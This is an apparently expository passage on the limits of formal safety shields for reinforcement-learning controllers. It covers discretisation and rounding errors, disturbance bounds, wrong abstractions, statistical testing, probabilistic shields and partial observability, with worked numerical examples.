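Euler's method can make a dangerous program look safe. Suppose the one-variable system x′ = 1.2x + u + d came from applying Euler's method to ẋ = 0.2x + u + d with one-second steps. With no disturbance and no push limit, the program u = −2.1x multiplies x by −0.9 at each Euler step, so x² always shrinks and is a valid certificate for the Euler model. The exact solution, with the push held constant for each second, multiplies x by about −1.10, so the real system swings further from zero at every step.

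Shorter steps make the error much smaller. With the 0.01-second steps that Zhu and colleagues used in their experiments, this program is safe under both calculations. The error in one step of length t is at most t²/2 times the largest second derivative during the step. For the Duffing oscillator with pushes of up to 10, this bound at their step length is about 0.023 in velocity and 0.007 in position anywhere in the safe box. A designer can add these amounts to the model as an extra disturbance, both when proving the backup program safe and when predicting the effect of the policy's action.

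This margin is usually larger than necessary. For the push of 14 at (2.5, 2), which the shield barely allows, Euler's method predicts a velocity of 1.947. The true value is about 1.945, which is slightly further inside the invariant.

Sum-of-squares optimization requires polynomials, but the pendulum's equation contains the sine of its angle, so Zhu and colleagues replace such terms with Taylor expansions. With two terms, for example, sin η becomes η − η³/6. This is accurate to within 0.0001 at 23 degrees, but at 90 degrees it gives 0.925 instead of 1. The error is in the dangerous direction, because gravity pulls the rod over less strongly in the model than in reality. A rigorous proof can again treat the error as a disturbance, since it is never more than |η|⁵/120.

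The certificate also does not cover what happens between time steps. Zhu and colleagues assume that the controller holds its action constant during a step, and their conditions cover only the states at the end of each step. Brorholt and colleagues likewise define a safe run by its states at the moments of decision. In both cases the system could leave the safe region and return before the next check. This matters more for controllers with longer time steps, since a car at 30 metres per second covers 30 centimetres in 0.01 seconds but 3 metres in 0.1 seconds. The designer can shrink the safe region by the distance the system can cover in one step, or use a reachability tool that encloses the whole path.

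Rounding is the least visible of these problems. Zhu and colleagues find their certificates with Mosek, a solver that works with rounded decimal numbers and satisfies its equations only approximately. Consider the polynomial

x² − 2xy + 0.999999999y²

The polynomial (x − y)² − 10⁻⁹y² is negative whenever x and y are equal and nonzero, but a solver accurate to eight digits could mistake it for a sum of squares. Zhu and colleagues also use a logic solver, Z3, but it checks a different condition, namely that the invariants cover the initial states.

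The designer can rule out such errors by converting the solver's coefficients to fractions and verifying the sum of squares without rounding, for example in a proof assistant. This is easier if the conditions hold with a margin. The identity that proved x² − 16 to be a certificate for the one-variable system had a margin of 0.6, so small changes to the coefficients would not invalidate the proof.

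### Limits of the model and the time horizon

Exact arithmetic can't verify the disturbance bounds. Zhu and colleagues assume that tight bounds can be estimated while the system runs, by fitting a normal distribution to data. But a normal distribution is unbounded, so any finite bound can be exceeded. With bounds at three standard deviations, a normally distributed disturbance exceeds them in 0.27% of steps, or about once every 3.7 seconds for a controller that acts 100 times a second. With bounds at five standard deviations, this happens about once every five hours. Most of these disturbances would be harmless, because the system is rarely at the edge of the invariant, but the proof doesn't cover them.

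REVEL, the system of Anderson and colleagues, has the same requirement, since it needs a set containing every possible outcome of each action. They say the way to obtain this set depends on the problem.

REVEL's guarantee in the experiments is also limited in time. The benchmarks use bounded-time properties, which require the backup program to be safe only for a fixed number of steps. The count restarts if the policy regains control within that time and moves to a state in the invariant, but the proof no longer applies if the backup program has to stay in control for longer.

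Sensor errors weaken a programmatic shield too. If the sensor in the one-variable system can be off by 0.1, the shield with the program u = −0.25x has to consider every state within 0.1 of the reading, so it can let the policy do nothing only up to a reading of 3.15 instead of 3.25. The designer also has to repeat the proof for the backup program, which now acts on an inaccurate reading. The invariant |x| ≤ 4 still holds here. At x = 4, the worst reading is 3.9, which leads to a push of −0.975 and a next state of at most 3.925.

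### When the abstraction is wrong

An automata-based shield's guarantee depends almost entirely on the abstraction, which Alshiekh and colleagues build by hand. For the hot-water tank, the guarantee assumes that the open valve never lets in more than 2 litres per second.

Suppose the open valve actually lets in 2.4 litres per second and nothing flows out. The shield allows the policy to open the valve at 93 litres, and the level then rises to 95.4, 97.8 and 100.2 litres. The first two rises each take the water up by two one-litre levels, which the model allows, so the shield detects nothing unusual. The third takes it up by three levels, which the model rules out, but this rise also overflows the tank, so the shield can't detect the mismatch in time to prevent it.

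In the safety game, this overflow counts as a win for the controller because the tank has departed from the model. As a result, after a mismatch at run time, the shield stays in the paradise state, where it allows every action. It no longer protects the tank, even if the valve returns to normal a second later.

A mismatch at least shows that the model is wrong, so a designer could use it to trigger an alarm. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends a fallback, such as braking, landing or allowing only the safest action, when a system leaves the winning region. The same fallback would be sensible after a mismatch, although the original proof wouldn't show that it is safe.

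Some hand-made abstractions have a comfortable safety margin. In the driving experiment of Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield receives a signal when the car is within 60 pixels of a wall. The car moves 3 pixels per step and can turn by 7.5 degrees per step, so its turning circle has a radius of about 23 pixels. It can therefore turn away in time even when heading straight for a wall. If it could turn only a third as sharply, it would need about 69 pixels, and a signal at 60 would come too late. Checking the game would not uncover the error, because the game is built from the model that contains it.

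Brorholt and colleagues compute the moves from equations or a simulator instead of guessing them, so the abstraction depends on the equations, as a programmatic shield does. Their sampling algorithm can miss moves. A rigorous reachability tool can't, but even it wouldn't detect that the equations leave out friction.

Another option is to learn the abstraction from experience. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, built an automaton from the policy's training runs and updated the shield as more data came in. They treated actions with unknown results as safe, because otherwise the policy could never have explored them. Such a learned model starts out including too few of the environment's possible behaviours, while a proof needs a model that includes all of them. They proved that the shield is safe once the learned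 automaton is a true abstraction, but the policy may have to make many mistakes before then. In a car-racing task, shielding reduced the number of training episodes with undesired behaviour by about 77%. In a grid world with a second robot, it reduced them only from 6,996 to 5,623, and the trained policies were safe in 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% without the shield.

### What a million safe episodes show

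When the moves come from sampling, the evidence for safety is statistical, as in Brorholt and colleagues' million test episodes with random actions. If the true failure rate is p per episode, the probability of seeing no failure in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 1% gives

p ≈ 4.6 / n

If a million episodes run without a violation, then at 99% confidence the failure rate is at most about 4.6 per million episodes. This fits the safety probability of at least 99.9995% that Brorholt and colleagues report for most of their systems. For the bouncing ball they report 99.9999%, which would take about 4.6 million episodes without a violation.

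Such a failure rate may or may not be good enough. A bouncing-ball episode lasts 120 seconds, so 1,000 copies of the system running all day would complete 720,000 episodes. Three failures a day among them would be consistent with the test.

The limit also applies only to the tested combination of shield and controller, so a test with a random agent doesn't cover every other controller. Suppose a violation requires one particular sequence of 20 decisions at the start of an episode, with two possible actions each time. A random agent produces that sequence about once in a million episodes, so there is a 39% chance that a million episodes never include it. A trained policy might follow the same sequence in every episode because it earns a high reward.

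Brorholt and colleagues computed a shield with JuliaReach, and its proven guarantee holds for every controller, including random agents, trained policies and policies that nobody has written yet. That guarantee and the statistical one from a million simulated episodes both depend on the model of the ball. The switching threshold in Aegis also has only statistical support.

### Shields that permit some risk

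The failure rate in a statistical test reflects the designer's uncertainty, since the true rate might be zero, whereas a probabilistic shield permits some risk by design. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives sensor failures as an example. Ignoring them is too optimistic, but if the designer assumes that the sensors could always fail, the shield may have no safe action to allow.

These guarantees usually cover a limited number of steps, because even a tiny risk becomes a near certainty if it recurs forever. If each step carries a risk of at most ε, given that nothing has gone wrong so far, then the risk over T steps is at most

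1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

which is never more than Tε. The table gives the highest total risk that each limit allows:

| Risk per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Zhu and colleagues' simulations lasted 5,000 steps, or 50 seconds. A shield that allowed a risk of 1 in 1,000 at every step would guarantee almost nothing over such a run. To keep the total risk below 1%, the risk per step would have to be about 2 in a million. The actual total may be much lower than the table suggests, because the risk at a step is below the limit when the system is far from danger.

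Recent work computes such shields without a known model. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) look for a set of states from which some policy can keep the system inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. They estimate this probability from recorded transitions.

Their method assumes a linear Markov decision process. The designer supplies features φ(x, u), numbers calculated from the state x and the action u. The probability that the next state lands in any region must be a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights that depend only on the region. The average of any bounded function of the next state is then also a weighted sum of the features, so ordinary regression can estimate it.

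The calculation runs backwards from the last step, where every state in the candidate set counts as safe and scores 1, and every other state scores 0. For each earlier step, regression predicts the average score after each action. The method then subtracts a margin for uncertainty, which is larger for actions unlike those in the data. Each state gets the score of its best action. After N rounds, the method keeps the states that score at least 1 − ε. If this shrinks the set, the calculation starts again with the smaller set.

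The result's risk ε concerns chance events while the system runs, and its confidence η concerns whether the data are representative. With ten steps and a confidence of 95%, for example, each step's estimate may have at most a 0.5% chance of being too optimistic. Unlike the learned automaton of Waga and colleagues, this method is conservative about actions with little data, but it needs an initial safe set from which to start exploring.

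Hashimoto and colleagues point out that the data used to choose a set can't also certify it, because a search through many sets may pick one that looks safe in that data only by chance. They therefore find a candidate with one dataset and test it on fresh data from independent runs. Testing several candidates on the same fresh data would bring the problem back.

Over more than one step, the shield also can't treat the actions on its list as interchangeable. An action is listed if some continuation keeps the risk low, but the policy might not choose that continuation. The earlier example of a policy that repeatedly took a 10% risk shows this problem. Hashimoto and colleagues write their online algorithm for N = 1, where every listed action is acceptable by itself, but the risks then add up over successive steps, as in the table.

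They tested the method on a version of MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They ran each of two learning algorithms with 30 random seeds. Only 9 of 30 runs were free of violations without the shield, compared with all 30 with it. The shield raised the number of runs in which one algorithm reached the goal from 23 to 28. For the other algorithm, the number fell from 23 to 20, probably because the shield restricted the fast movements needed to build momentum.

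The theorem doesn't fully cover this experiment. Each combination of the car's position, velocity and action leads to a single next point. No finite list of features can represent infinitely many such points as weighted sums, so the linear assumption can't hold exactly here. The experiment also used a hand-tuned uncertainty margin. The 30 safe runs alone rule out only failure rates above about 14%, at 99% confidence.

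### When the shield can't see the whole state

The shields so far require the state to be known, at least up to a small error, but a robot may be unable to tell two corridors apart. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* describes shields that keep a list of every state the system might be in. After each action, the shield computes where each of these states could lead, then removes the results that don't match the new observation. It allows an action only if the resulting list stays in a winning region of such lists. The shield needs a model of which moves and observations are possible, but not their probabilities. If the model leaves out a real move, the true state can drop off the list, and the guarantee no longer holds. The number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of states. An 8 by 8 grid has 64 positions and about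 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible lists, while a quarter of the grid has 16 positions and 65,535 lists. Splitting the problem into such parts, with some extra states at the borders, let the method handle environments about 100 times larger than earlier methods could.
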